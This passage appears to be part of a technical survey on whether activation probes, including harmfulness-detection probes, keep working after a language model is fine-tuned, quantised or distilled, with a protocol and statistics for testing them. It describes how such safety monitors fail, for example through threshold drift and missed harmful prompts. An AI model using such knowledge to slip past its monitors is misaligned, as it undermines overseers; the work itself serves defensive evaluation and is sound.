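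Alpman and Altun gave anchors from the task only to the rotation, which improved to 0.902, so a comparison in which both methods get such anchors is still missing. The rotation is the better choice for an owner who has only neutral text. It also needs far less computation and storage, because it uses one layer and one dot product, while the all-layer angles need every layer and 148 MB of stored anchors. For an owner with unlabelled prompts from real use, it is not yet known which method is more accurate.

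### Stitching models and translating search indexes

*Model stitching*, a related use of maps between models, feeds one model's activations through a simple map into another model. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained linear maps with an offset between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, one in each direction, and added a penalty if the two maps failed to undo each other.

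Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70m and applied them unchanged to activations from Pythia-160m that had been mapped into the smaller model's activation space. Averaged over eight classification datasets, accuracy was close to that of probes trained on the larger model. The maps did much worse on a stricter test. When Gemma-2-2B's activations were mapped into Gemma-2-9B and the larger model's upper layers finished the computation, the error in predicting text was 39% higher than for Gemma-2-9B alone. A map can evidently keep two classes separable without preserving everything the later layers need. Chen and colleagues tested only pairs of models trained on the same data, and they didn't try a pure rotation for comparison.

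Search engines have the same problem with their stored document embeddings. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) keeps the old index and maps each query embedding from the new model into the old model's embedding space, using a map fitted on 20,000 documents embedded by both models. With a rotation as the map, the search found 94% to 97% as many of the new model's ten nearest documents as it did after re-embedding the whole collection. With a small neural network, it found 98% to 99% as many.

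The flexible map works better for search, the reverse of the result for probes. This is because search depends on the whole vector rather than a single direction, so a close fit matters most, and because the 20,000 documents come from the same collection that the queries search.

The high scores are harder to accept. A perfect map would reproduce the old model's query embedding, so the search would return the old model's results. A score of 99% therefore implies that the old and new models have almost the same top ten documents out of a million, which would mean the upgrade changed very little. Vejendla also reports 59% to 72% for text queries with no map. The two text models have different widths (384 and 768) and separate origins, so the score should be near zero.

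Zhao and colleagues found that such maps mostly do worse than keeping the old model, which is more consistent with that limit. Neither study tests a classifier. A map may find the right documents but lose the one direction a probe needs, or it may keep that direction but ruin a search index.

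## Whether artificial shifts predict natural ones

Artificial drift reportedly makes a probe useless, but the damage from real updates depends on the kind of update. An artificial test that gets the size of the damage wrong could still be useful if it showed which classifiers are most fragile. Researchers in image classification have studied for years whether artificial tests predict either, using input shifts instead of model updates.

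### Altered photographs and new photographs

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, was long the standard test for image classifiers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five strengths. The corruptions include random noise, blur, simulated snow and JPEG compression. To calculate a classifier's score, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided its total error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an early network, and averaged the 15 ratios.

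ResNet-50 scored 76.7, better than the 100 that AlexNet scores by definition, but it also made fewer errors on unaltered images (23.9% against 43.5%). Counting only the errors that the corruptions added, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the newer networks were no more robust than AlexNet. They still expected that better results on ImageNet-C "should indicate general robustness gains", because the corruptions are so varied.

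A natural shift to compare with arrived the same year. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's original collection procedure and gathered 10,000 new photographs, now called ImageNetV2. Accuracy fell by roughly 10 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. A straight line describes the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

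Recht and colleagues think the new images are slightly harder, since they could restore the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest candidates.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, then tested 204 models in 213 settings, both artificial and natural. A more accurate model tends to do better on every test, so they measured *effective robustness*, the accuracy a model has beyond what its original accuracy predicts:

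ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the original images, acc₂ is its accuracy after the shift, and β is the trend among ordinary models. By the line above, a model with 80% on ImageNet should reach 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If it reaches 70%, its effective robustness is 1.4 points. (Taori and colleagues fitted their trend on a transformed scale, so their values differ slightly.)

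Robustness to corruptions hardly predicted robustness to natural shifts. Among models with a robustness method or extra training data, its correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to fool a classifier, the correlation was −0.05. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural robustness better than the average over all corruptions did. But models trained on those corruptions gained little on new datasets, so the link doesn't seem to be causal.

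Larger and more varied training data helped most, but not by much. In the best case it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, and one model trained on 300 million images showed no improvement. Training on artificially distorted images did help with one natural shift, giving 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

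*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected ten datasets with real shifts from other fields. Accuracy at recognising tumours in tissue slides fell from 93.2% to 70.3% at a new hospital. On Civil Comments, the dataset that Sahoo and colleagues used, a toxicity classifier was 92.2% accurate on average but only 56.0% accurate for the worst-served demographic group. A toxicity classifier can therefore fail badly for some groups without any model update.

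Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which accuracy drops and left out real shifts that had little effect. WILDS therefore shows that real shifts can greatly reduce accuracy, but not how often they do. A collection of model updates chosen in the same way would exaggerate the danger to probes.

### Why later studies found closer agreement

*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) reports correlations of 0.86 and 0.92 between ImageNetV2 and two artificial benchmarks, ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, because Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, without correcting for how accurate a model was to begin with.

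The correction matters because the line that Recht and colleagues found implies a drop of 20.2 − 0.11 × original accuracy, so more accurate models lose less. If they also lose less under corruption, the two drops will correlate even when no model is more robust than its accuracy predicts. Laugros and colleagues say that their models have comparable accuracy, but the 21 models include ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, whose error rates on ImageNet are 30.2% and 23.9%. The two studies also tested different models, so the correction may not explain the whole gap.

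Their more useful finding is that more varied sets of corruptions correlate slightly better with natural test sets. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, roughly by whether training on one protects a model against another. Sets of six corruptions from only two groups had an average correlation of 0.668 with five natural test sets. The correlation rose to 0.716 with one corruption from each group, and to 0.748 with 18 corruptions spread evenly over the groups.

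*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores of models that label every pixel of a street scene. Each model is scored on artificially altered images and on real photographs taken at night or in bad weather.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
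| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that researchers don't need to collect real images. The other rows make that conclusion hard to accept. The correlations also use raw scores, so generally better models do well on both tests, which raises the correlation. Oddly, artificial frost predicted performance in real fog much better than artificial fog did. A corruption's name is evidently a poor guide to what it imitates, so a formula for random noise labelled "quantisation error" may not imitate real quantisation error.

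### The strength of a shift and its resemblance to the real one

Even a realistic shift can mislead if it has the wrong strength. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to produce 14 kinds of shift, such as heavy snow or a painted style, at five strengths each, controlled by LoRA adapters on the generator. Among more than 40 classifiers tested, the ranking stayed the same at every strength for some shifts but changed for others. In the painted style, a standard vision transformer lost the least accuracy of the compared architectures when the shift was weak, but fell behind when it was strong. To choose between two models, a developer would need to know how strong the real shift will be.

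Dünkel and colleagues also compared their generated weather images with real photographs. A ResNet-50 classifier stayed at about 95% accuracy until the slider reached 1.5 and began to decline at 2.0, but its accuracy never fell as low as on the real photographs. They suggest that the real photographs also differ in other ways, such as image quality and size. If so, generated images are better for studying snow alone but less reliable for predicting how a deployed classifier will perform, because it has to cope with all the differences together.

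The best evidence that artificial shifts predict natural ones comes from medical imaging. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained a generative model to show what a patient's X-ray would have looked like on a different make of scanner. They trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, each on images from one of two makes, and tested them on simulated and real images from the other make. Across the 18 classifiers, changes in performance on the simulated images had a correlation of 0.93 with changes on the real ones. The best of five simple alterations, a change in sharpness, had a correlation of only 0.30.

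The 0.93 correlation is less impressive as evidence that the method can rank classifiers. The 18 results form two groups of nine, because performance fell when classifiers moved to one make of scanner and rose when they moved to the other. A test that got only the direction right would still produce a high correlation. Stammel and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Of the 153 pairs, 81 combine one classifier from each group, so a test that separated the groups perfectly but ranked classifiers at random within them would score about 81/153, or 0.53. The simulation scored 0.49, so it seems to have predicted which change of scanner lowers performance, but not which classifier's performance would fall most.

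The other results are mixed but mostly favourable:

- **Patient sex.** The correlation was 0.85 when classifiers trained on one sex met images of the other. Here τ was 0.70, so the simulation did rank classifiers within the groups to some extent.
- **Scanner and sex together.** The correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.44 for the best simple alteration.
- **Mammography.** The correlation fell to 0.69. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 96% of cases but underestimated its size.

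The method worked because Stammel and colleagues modelled the actual shift, training the generator on images from both makes of scanner without using diagnoses. The generator could not have imitated a scanner without images from it, so even this artificial test depended on samples of the real shift.

### The same angle, different damage

Nobody has run a comparison like Taori and colleagues' for model updates, testing the same probes on both artificial drift and real updates. The closest substitute is to compare separate studies by how far the embeddings turned. In an appendix, Tsatsos reports the cosine between each prompt's activation in the base model and in its distilled successor. The averages ranged from 0.79 to 0.96, or angles of about 38° to 16°. By Sahoo and colleagues' formula, Gaussian noise at σ = 0.02 turns an embedding by about 31°, which is inside that range. Tsatsos's frozen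 probes had nearly the same AUC on the same prompts after distillation, whereas Sahoo and colleagues report AUC at chance after the noise.

Part of this contrast comes from the reported collapse, which is larger than the noise formula can explain. But noise should still do more damage than most other movements of the same size. Take an invented probe with an AUC of 0.90 on embeddings of length 1 with 896 coordinates. Suppose that any two texts have an average cosine of 0.9, and that texts within a class vary equally in every direction. There are many ways to turn each embedding by about 31°:

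| Movement | Effect on the scores | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The same vector added to every embedding | All scores shift equally | 0.90 |
| A different movement for each text, always at right angles to the probe's weights | None | 0.90 |
| One rotation for all texts, which also turns the class direction by 31° | Class separation falls to 86% | 0.86 |
| Independent noise in every coordinate | Spread within each class grows 2.1 times | 0.73 |

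The score identity, with its common part m and remainder r(x), explains all four rows. In the first row, the whole change is in m. In the second, both parts are zero. In the third, r(x) depends on the text's original embedding, so similar texts move in similar ways and much of the order survives. In the fourth, r(x) is unrelated to the text and only adds spread, which is large compared with the existing spread because these texts differ so little from one another.

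Several results suggest that real updates mostly resemble the first three rows. Duan's realignment repaired probes by applying the same linear map to every text, which would have failed if every text had moved independently. In Shire and Kim's tests, thresholds failed but AUC barely changed, as would happen after a large common shift. After distillation, Tsatsos's frozen probes kept more class separation than expected from how far the class direction rotated, which fits movement at right angles to the probes' weights.

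Testing with independent noise can also make an update look safer than it is. Such noise has no common part, so it can't reproduce the most frequent failure in Shire and Kim's tests. When Mistral-7B changed from its base to its chat version, false alarms rose from 1% to 15% with almost no loss of AUC. For bell-shaped scores and a starting AUC between 0.80 and 0.99, noise that lowered AUC by the same amount would widen the scores by at most 8%, and false alarms would stay below 2%.

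The comparison of angles has serious limits:

- **How the cosine was measured.** Tsatsos's figures come from a preliminary run that he documented less fully than his main experiment. He doesn't state the layer, or whether he rescaled the coordinates first. This could matter a great deal. If one coordinate held half of an activation's squared length and an update halved it in every text, the cosine would fall to 0.95 (an angle of 18°). A probe with no weight on that coordinate would give exactly the same scores.
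- **Where the AUCs come from.** The changes in AUC belong to the main experiment, so we can't match a particular angle to a particular loss.
- **The noise angle is a calculation.** It assumes a width of 896, which may not be the width of the model that Sahoo and colleagues used.
- **Different models and tasks.** One study looked for toxicity in news comments using small models, and the other looked for harmful requests using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.
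- **Different pooling.** Tsatsos averaged eight tokens and Sahoo and colleagues used one, so the same update could give a smaller angle in his setup.

We therefore can't use the comparison to measure how much safer distillation is than noise. But it shows that the angle alone is not enough to predict the damage, and the calculation in the table supports this without relying on either experiment.

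### Building a more faithful test

To improve artificial tests, researchers could first measure how far real updates move embeddings, and then in which direction. A developer could run a fixed set of texts through the versions of a model from before and after a past update, and record the displacement Δ(x) of each text. The developer could then use those displacements to simulate the next update when testing a new probe. No published study seems to have tried this.

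Each displacement has to stay linked to the text it came from. Suppose an update halves every score. The order of the texts doesn't change, so an AUC of 0.90 stays at 0.90. If the tester gives each text the displacement of another text chosen at random, the displacements act like noise and AUC falls to about 0.86. Sampling displacements at random would bring back some of the problem the test was meant to solve. It is better to fit a map from old to new activations, then add random variation only for the part the map can't explain.

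This works only within one line of models, because displacements measured in Llama mean nothing in Qwen's coordinates. A tester could still carry over summaries, such as the sizes of the common shift and of the remainder, measured relative to the spread of the scores.

The developer would then need to check the test against real updates that played no part in building it, comparing predicted and actual changes in AUC and false alarms for each update. The test should also do better than a simple forecast. Duan's tables of average past losses by property and type of update predicted the order of losses fairly well, so an elaborate simulation that can't beat them isn't worth the effort.

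Such a simulation is also less necessary here than in medicine. A hospital may have few labelled images from a new scanner, and collecting more takes time. A probe's owner usually has labelled texts already and can run them through the new model as soon as it exists to measure the real displacements. Simulation is mainly useful before then, for example when a developer must choose a probe design and expects several updates over the following year.

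Simple artificial tests still have other uses. Koh and colleagues note that artificial shifts allow controlled experiments because they isolate one factor at a time. For probes, three uses seem reasonable:

1. **Checking the code.** Adding the same vector to every embedding must leave a linear probe's AUC unchanged, as long as nothing rescales the embeddings afterwards. If AUC falls, the test has a bug.
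2. **Finding a worst case.** A displacement of length δ can change a score by at most ‖w‖δ, where ‖w‖ is the length of the probe's weight vector. A text whose score is further than that from the threshold can't change sides. This limit is very cautious, since in Shire and Kim's safety fine-tuning only about 4% of the average shift's length lay along the probe's direction.
3. **Testing the alarms.** A developer who monitors a probe for drift can add a shift of known size and see whether the monitor detects it. Average confidence would often fail this test.

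## How to design an evaluation on real updates

Running labelled texts through a model before and after an update takes little compute, but the result is easy to misread if the two versions differ in several ways, the test set is small, or nobody checks the threshold.

### The protocol

1. **Pick two versions that differ in one way.** Consecutive releases often don't qualify. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared six pairs of releases. From Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B the width grew from 3,584 to 4,096, so a frozen probe can't run on the new model. Mistral-7B's chat model kept its width from v0.2 to v0.3 but gained 768 vocabulary tokens. To isolate quantisation or fine-tuning, the evaluator should apply it to a saved checkpoint and change nothing else.
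2. **Freeze the probe and the software.** Choose the layer using the old model only, then change nothing about the probe. Tsatsos notes that the software library he used returns the last layer's activations after a final normalisation, and those of all other layers before it. A different library version could change such details, so the version needs fixing too.
3. **Fix the inputs down to the token.** Alpman and Altun set the date in the Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 chat templates to 26 July 2024 for every run. Otherwise the same prompt could produce different tokens on different days.
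4. **Keep the test texts clean.** Duan removed exact duplicates, kept prompts built from the same template on one side of the train–test split, and checked that the safety and privacy tuning data didn't repeat the probes' texts. Alpman and Altun discarded early versions of some tasks because a prompt's length or template gave away its label.
5. **Write down the failure criteria before the run**, as Duan did. It helps to record predictions as well. Alpman and Altun predicted that logistic probes transfer badly because much of their weight lies outside the directions that the anchor texts cover. The correlation turned out to be 0.01, and they reported the failure.
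6. **Score the same held-out texts with both models, and save every score.** An evaluator who keeps only the AUCs can't later check thresholds or individual decisions.
7. **Report each property, layer and update separately.** A single average would hide, for example, how much worse personal-information probes did than refusal-compliance probes in Duan's benchmark.

### What each control rules out

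A *retrained probe* shows whether a fall in AUC comes from outdated probe weights or from classes that have become harder to separate. It should use the same training texts and settings as the frozen probe, or the comparison will mix the effect of the update with that of better training.

A *text-only classifier* doesn't use the model's activations, so model updates can't affect it. It shows how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the wording alone. Tsatsos tried several versions on XSTest. One that used single words had an AUC of 0.679, and one that used only the prompt's length had an AUC of 0.508, which rules out length as a shortcut. He also cites Wang and colleagues, who found that simple word counts matched probes at detecting malicious requests.

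QLoRA quantises the model and trains an adapter, so evaluating it needs two controls: the untuned 4-bit model, and the 16-bit model with the same adapter training. If quantisation alone costs 0.005 of AUC and LoRA alone costs 0.040, a QLoRA loss near 0.045 is the sum of the two, and a much larger loss means that the combination does extra harm. Duan looked for this extra harm by comparing which probes had large drops under each method. Of the cells with a large drop under LoRA or merged LoRA, 98% had one under both. The overlap between QLoRA and either kind of LoRA was about 74%, which Duan takes as a sign of failures specific to tuning a quantised model. If the comparison included all three LoRA adapters, their different training data could explain part of the gap.

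Repeating the tuning with different seeds shows whether a loss in classifier performance comes from the training recipe or from one unlucky run. A researcher needs several seeds to claim that safety tuning damages probes, but a developer about to release a particular adapter only needs to test that adapter.

*Random and shuffled maps*, which Duan used, are controls for realignment. If a random orthogonal map repaired the probe, the test would be faulty. If a map fitted on shuffled pairs worked as well as the real one, the repair would depend only on each model's average and spread, not on pairing embeddings of the same text.

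Another easy control is to run the old model twice, changing the batch size or hardware between runs. The weights are identical, so any difference in the scores is noise from the computation. The scores have to change by more than this noise after an update before the change can be attributed to the update.

### Thresholds

AUC doesn't measure whether the old threshold still works. In several cases in Shire and Kim's tests, the threshold failed while AUC barely changed. A report should therefore include the false-alarm rate and recall at the old threshold, and recall after resetting the threshold to the intended false-alarm rate. Recall at the old threshold is misleading by itself, because an upward shift shared by all scores raises it along with the false-alarm rate.

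Measuring the probe at both the old threshold and a reset one shows what needs fixing. If false alarms have tripled at the old threshold but recall at the reset threshold is unchanged, a new threshold is enough. If recall at the reset threshold has fallen, the probe has become worse at telling the classes apart.

The evaluation should use many benign prompts, drawn from the traffic that the probe will monitor because thresholds transfer poorly between datasets. Suppose the owner sets a 1% threshold at the tenth-highest score among 1,000 benign prompts. Even before any update, the true false-alarm rate would lie between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of repeated samples. With 10,000 prompts, the range is 0.8% to 1.2%. Because of this sampling error, the evaluator should measure the old model's false-alarm rate on the test prompts instead of assuming that it is 1%.

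### Negative flips

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual decisions change. A *negative flip* is an example that the old system got right and the new one gets wrong. A *positive flip* is the reverse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on about 5.2%.

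Here is an invented update tested on 1,000 texts:

| | New system right | New system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old system right | 860 | 40 (negative flips) |
| Old system wrong | 45 (positive flips) | 55 |

Accuracy rises from 90.0% to 90.5%, although 40 texts have become errors. Studies divide this number in different ways:

- Yan and colleagues divide by all texts, which gives 4.0%.
- Sheng and Lu divide by the texts that the old system got right, which gives 40/900, or 4.4%.
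- Yan and colleagues also report a *relative* rate, which divides the 4.0% by the rate to expect if the two systems made their errors independently. Here that is 0.900 × 0.095 = 8.6%, so the relative rate is 47%.

The choice matters most when the old system is often wrong. Between the chat versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Sheng and Lu found 277 negative flips on 3,000 hard multiple-choice questions. This is 9.2% of all questions but 29.1% of the 951 that the old model had answered correctly. Accuracy changed by only 0.6 points. (These are the models' own answers, not a probe's decisions, but the arithmetic is the same.)

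For a safety probe, the evaluator should count flips separately for each class, because a negative flip on a harmful text is a new miss and one on a benign text is a new false alarm.

Retraining can also cause flips. Yan and colleagues trained the same image architecture twice and found negative flips on 6.44% of images. Backward-compatible training, which Shen and colleagues developed for face search, hardly changed this rate (6.39%). *Focal distillation* reduced it to 2.35% with almost the same overall error. It penalizes differences between the new model's outputs and the old model's, with extra weight on examples the old model got right. An owner could try this when retraining a probe, though nobody seems to have done so. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) connects flips to small margins, where a slight shift of the decision boundary can change a correct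 prediction. It therefore makes sense to look first at texts that score just on the correct side of the threshold.

### How many examples

The Hanley–McNeil formula gives the approximate standard error of an AUC of A, measured on n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

Q₁ estimates the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. For an AUC of 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818, Q₂ is 0.853 and A² is 0.810. With 150 examples in each class, roughly the size of Duan's larger test sets, this gives

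SE² = (0.09 + 149 × 0.0082 + 149 × 0.0426) / 22,500 = 0.00034

so the standard error is about 0.018. With 500 examples in each class it is about 0.010.

An evaluation of an update compares two AUCs. If both have this standard error and their sampling errors have correlation r, the standard error of the difference is SE × √(2(1 − r)). Separate test sets give r = 0. When both models score the same texts, a text that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so most of the luck in choosing the texts cancels out. The table shows the half-width of a 95% interval for the change in AUC:

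| Examples per class | Separate test sets | Same texts, r = 0.8 | Same texts, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | ±0.051 | ±0.023 | ±0.016 |
| 500 | ±0.028 | ±0.013 | ±0.009 |

With 150 examples per class and separate test sets before and after the update, even a loss of 0.05, Duan's criterion for a large drop, could be due to chance. Scoring the same texts both times gives a more precise estimate of the loss. If the two sets of results correlate at r = 0.8, the estimate is as precise as one from separate test sets five times as large.

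Resampling accounts for r, so the evaluator doesn't need to know it in advance. The evaluator draws texts at random with replacement within each class, computes both AUCs on that draw, and records the difference. After 1,000 repeats, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Texts built from the same template should be included or left out together.

Using the same test examples before and after the update also makes the estimated change in accuracy more precise. In the table of flips, the 0.5-point gain has a standard error of √85/1,000, or 0.9 points, because only the 85 changed decisions contribute to it. With two separate test sets of 1,000 examples each, the standard error would be 1.3 points. In both cases, the gain could be due to chance.

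A test that finds no significant loss doesn't show that the probe is stable, because a small test often misses a real loss. Tsatsos therefore reports similar observed accuracy without claiming to have demonstrated equivalence. To show stability, the evaluator can set the largest acceptable loss beforehand and pass the probe only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below that limit.

### Results that share models, prompts or probes

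A large benchmark can look more precise than it is. Duan's 720 LoRA cells come from 24 combinations of model, adapter and property. Each combination has 30 cells (six layers and five probe seeds), all tested on the same texts and the same updated model. If one of the 30 has a large drop, the others are more likely to have one too. A standard approximation for such data is

effective number of cells = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

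where n is the number of cells, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between cells in a group. Duan doesn't report ρ. If it were 0.5, the 720 cells would be worth 720/15.5, or about 46 independent ones.

Duan's 95% interval for the share of LoRA cells with a large drop is 40% to 47%, calculated as if the cells were independent. With an effective sample size of 46 cells, the interval would be about 29% to 58%. That range is still far above the 2% for quantisation, but it is too wide to tell whether QLoRA, at 54%, is worse than LoRA.

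*Clustered resampling* deals with this by drawing whole groups at random instead of single cells, so all 30 cells are included or left out together. If results overlap in two ways, the evaluator can resample both kinds of group, as Alpman and Altun did with the old and new models in their pairs. The method needs a reasonable number of groups. With only two models, a draw contains one model twice, the other twice, or one of each, and these can't represent the variety of models in use. In that case, it is better to report each model separately and not to generalise.

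Testing many combinations of property and layer also produces false positives. Four properties at six layers make 24 tests, and at the usual 5% level about one will look significant even if nothing has changed. Alpman and Altun used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/24, the next below 0.05/23, and so on.

### What unlabelled texts can show

Labelling takes time and money, so it would help to estimate a probe's accuracy without labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can do this for every kind of shift. Labelled old data and unlabelled new data determine a classifier's accuracy on the new data only if some assumption also fixes how labels relate to inputs there. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution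 Shift* (2026) shows that more unlabelled data doesn't help. The extra data describes the inputs more precisely but doesn't show which labels belong to them.

Estimates based on confidence usually assume that the same input keeps the same label probabilities. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that these estimates fail when the assumption doesn't hold. The assumption is especially doubtful for a probe, because its input is the embedding and an update changes the relation between embeddings and labels.

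The simplest estimate is *average confidence*: if a classifier is 90% confident on average, assume that it is right 90% of the time. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) points out that this overstates accuracy when a detector is overconfident on unfamiliar signals. Garg and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC) instead:

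1. On labelled old data, find the confidence level t such that the share of examples below t equals the error rate.
2. On unlabelled new data, count the share of examples below t. This is the estimated error rate.

On a range of input shifts in images and text, ATC's estimates of accuracy were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But ATC can fail when an update shifts all of a probe's scores by the same amount. For example, a well-calibrated probe with bell-shaped scores and an AUC of 0.90, tested on equal numbers of harmful and benign texts, is 82% accurate at a threshold of zero. If an update adds 2.0 to every score, accuracy falls to 70%, because many benign texts now score above zero. Most scores also move farther from zero, so the accuracy estimates from average confidence and ATC both rise to 85%.

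A third approach reweights the old labelled examples so that they resemble the new data. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for tabular data and notes that reweighting can be expected to work only if some single classifier does well on both old and new data. Retraining the embedding model from a new random start can violate this condition, because two runs can store the same information in swapped coordinates.

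Agreement between classifiers is another possible source of information. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when accuracies on original and shifted data fall on a straight line, the rates at which pairs of classifiers agree fall on nearly the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so an evaluator can use it to find the slope a and offset b, then calculate

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

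For example, with a = 0.9 and b = −0.3, an accuracy of 90% becomes about 80%. The study found the pattern in many neural networks but doesn't claim it is universal.

The method fails when the classifiers make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested it on linear probes that share one frozen image model. The accuracy estimates on corrupted images were off by 36% to 37% on average when the probes differed only in the order or choice of their training data, and by 15% when they differed in their random starting weights. Duan's five probes per setting differ in their choice of training examples, which is one of the less useful ways. Random starting weights wouldn't help either, because a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has only one best solution, which full training reaches from any start.

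Shared mistakes are common in language models too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For a yes-or-no probe, the figure is always 100%, because there is only one wrong answer.

Uneven class proportions also cause problems. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) ranked image models for blood cells by how evenly their predictions spread over the cell types. The ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with real performance when all types were equally common, but it failed consistently when they weren't. Safety probes usually run on uneven classes too, because harmful requests are a tiny share of most traffic.

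Predicting which individual examples will flip is no easier. Sheng and Lu ranked multiple-choice questions by the new model's confidence. Among questions that the old model had answered correctly, low confidence identified negative flips with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. Without labels, the ranking has to include all questions, and the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.63. Ranking by how far the model's activation had moved did no better, with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.62.

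An evaluator of a model update has an advantage over people who study input shifts, because the same texts can go through both models. If a yes-or-no probe changes its decision on 3% of the texts, its accuracy on the whole set can't have changed by more than 3 points, whatever the labels are. Finding the exact change only requires labelling that 3%, because the other decisions are the same as before. If that is too many to label, a random sample of them gives an estimate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) studies how to make efficient use of a small number of labels.

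The 3-point limit is weak protection when harmful prompts are rare. If they make up 0.1% of traffic, the probe could start to miss all of them and lose only 0.1 points of accuracy. Labeling should therefore start with the texts that the probe flagged before the update but no longer flags.

### A worked plan for one update

Suppose a company runs a chat model with a harmfulness probe set to flag 1% of benign prompts. The company wants to merge in a LoRA adapter trained on customer-service conversations.

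**Before training the adapter**, the company writes down three conditions for keeping the probe as it is:

- The 95% interval for the change in AUC lies entirely above −0.03.
- The false-alarm rate at the old threshold stays between 0.5% and 2%.
- The 95% interval for the change in recall, with the threshold reset to 1% false alarms for each version, lies entirely above −5 points.

The evaluation uses 500 harmful and 500 benign labelled prompts, plus 10,000 recent prompts from real traffic. None of the labelled prompts appear in the training data of the probe or the adapter. The company uses half of the traffic to reset thresholds and the other half to measure false alarms. Staff don't have to label all 10,000 traffic prompts, because only the highest-scoring ones affect a 1% threshold. They read those and remove any that are harmful.

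The company runs the old model, the old model again with a different batch size, and the updated model, all with the same template, date and software. It also trains a new probe on the updated model and a text-only classifier on the same training prompts.

**The results**, in this invented case, are:

| Measure | Old model | Updated model | Change (95% interval) | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
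| AUC | 0.940 | 0.932 | −0.008 (−0.018 to +0.002) | Met |
| False alarms, old threshold | 1.1% | 3.4% | +2.3 points | Not met |
| Recall, reset threshold | 78.0% | 75.4% | −2.6 points (−4.9 to −0.3) | Met, narrowly |

The retrained probe has an AUC of 0.941 on the updated model, and the text-only classifier has 0.78. The frozen probe therefore still uses much more than the wording, and retraining could raise its AUC by at most about 0.01. The old threshold has failed, so the company resets it on the first half of the traffic and confirms a false-alarm rate near 1% on the second half. It then releases the adapter with the new threshold. It also schedules a retrained probe because recall only just met its condition.

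With other results, the company would have acted differently:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| All three conditions met | Keep the probe and its threshold |
| AUC or recall fails, retrained probe does well | Realign or retrain, reset the threshold, and repeat the test on fresh prompts |
| AUC or recall fails, retrained probe also does badly | Try other layers or another kind of monitor before releasing the adapter |
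| An interval extends past its limit but includes zero | Label more prompts before deciding |
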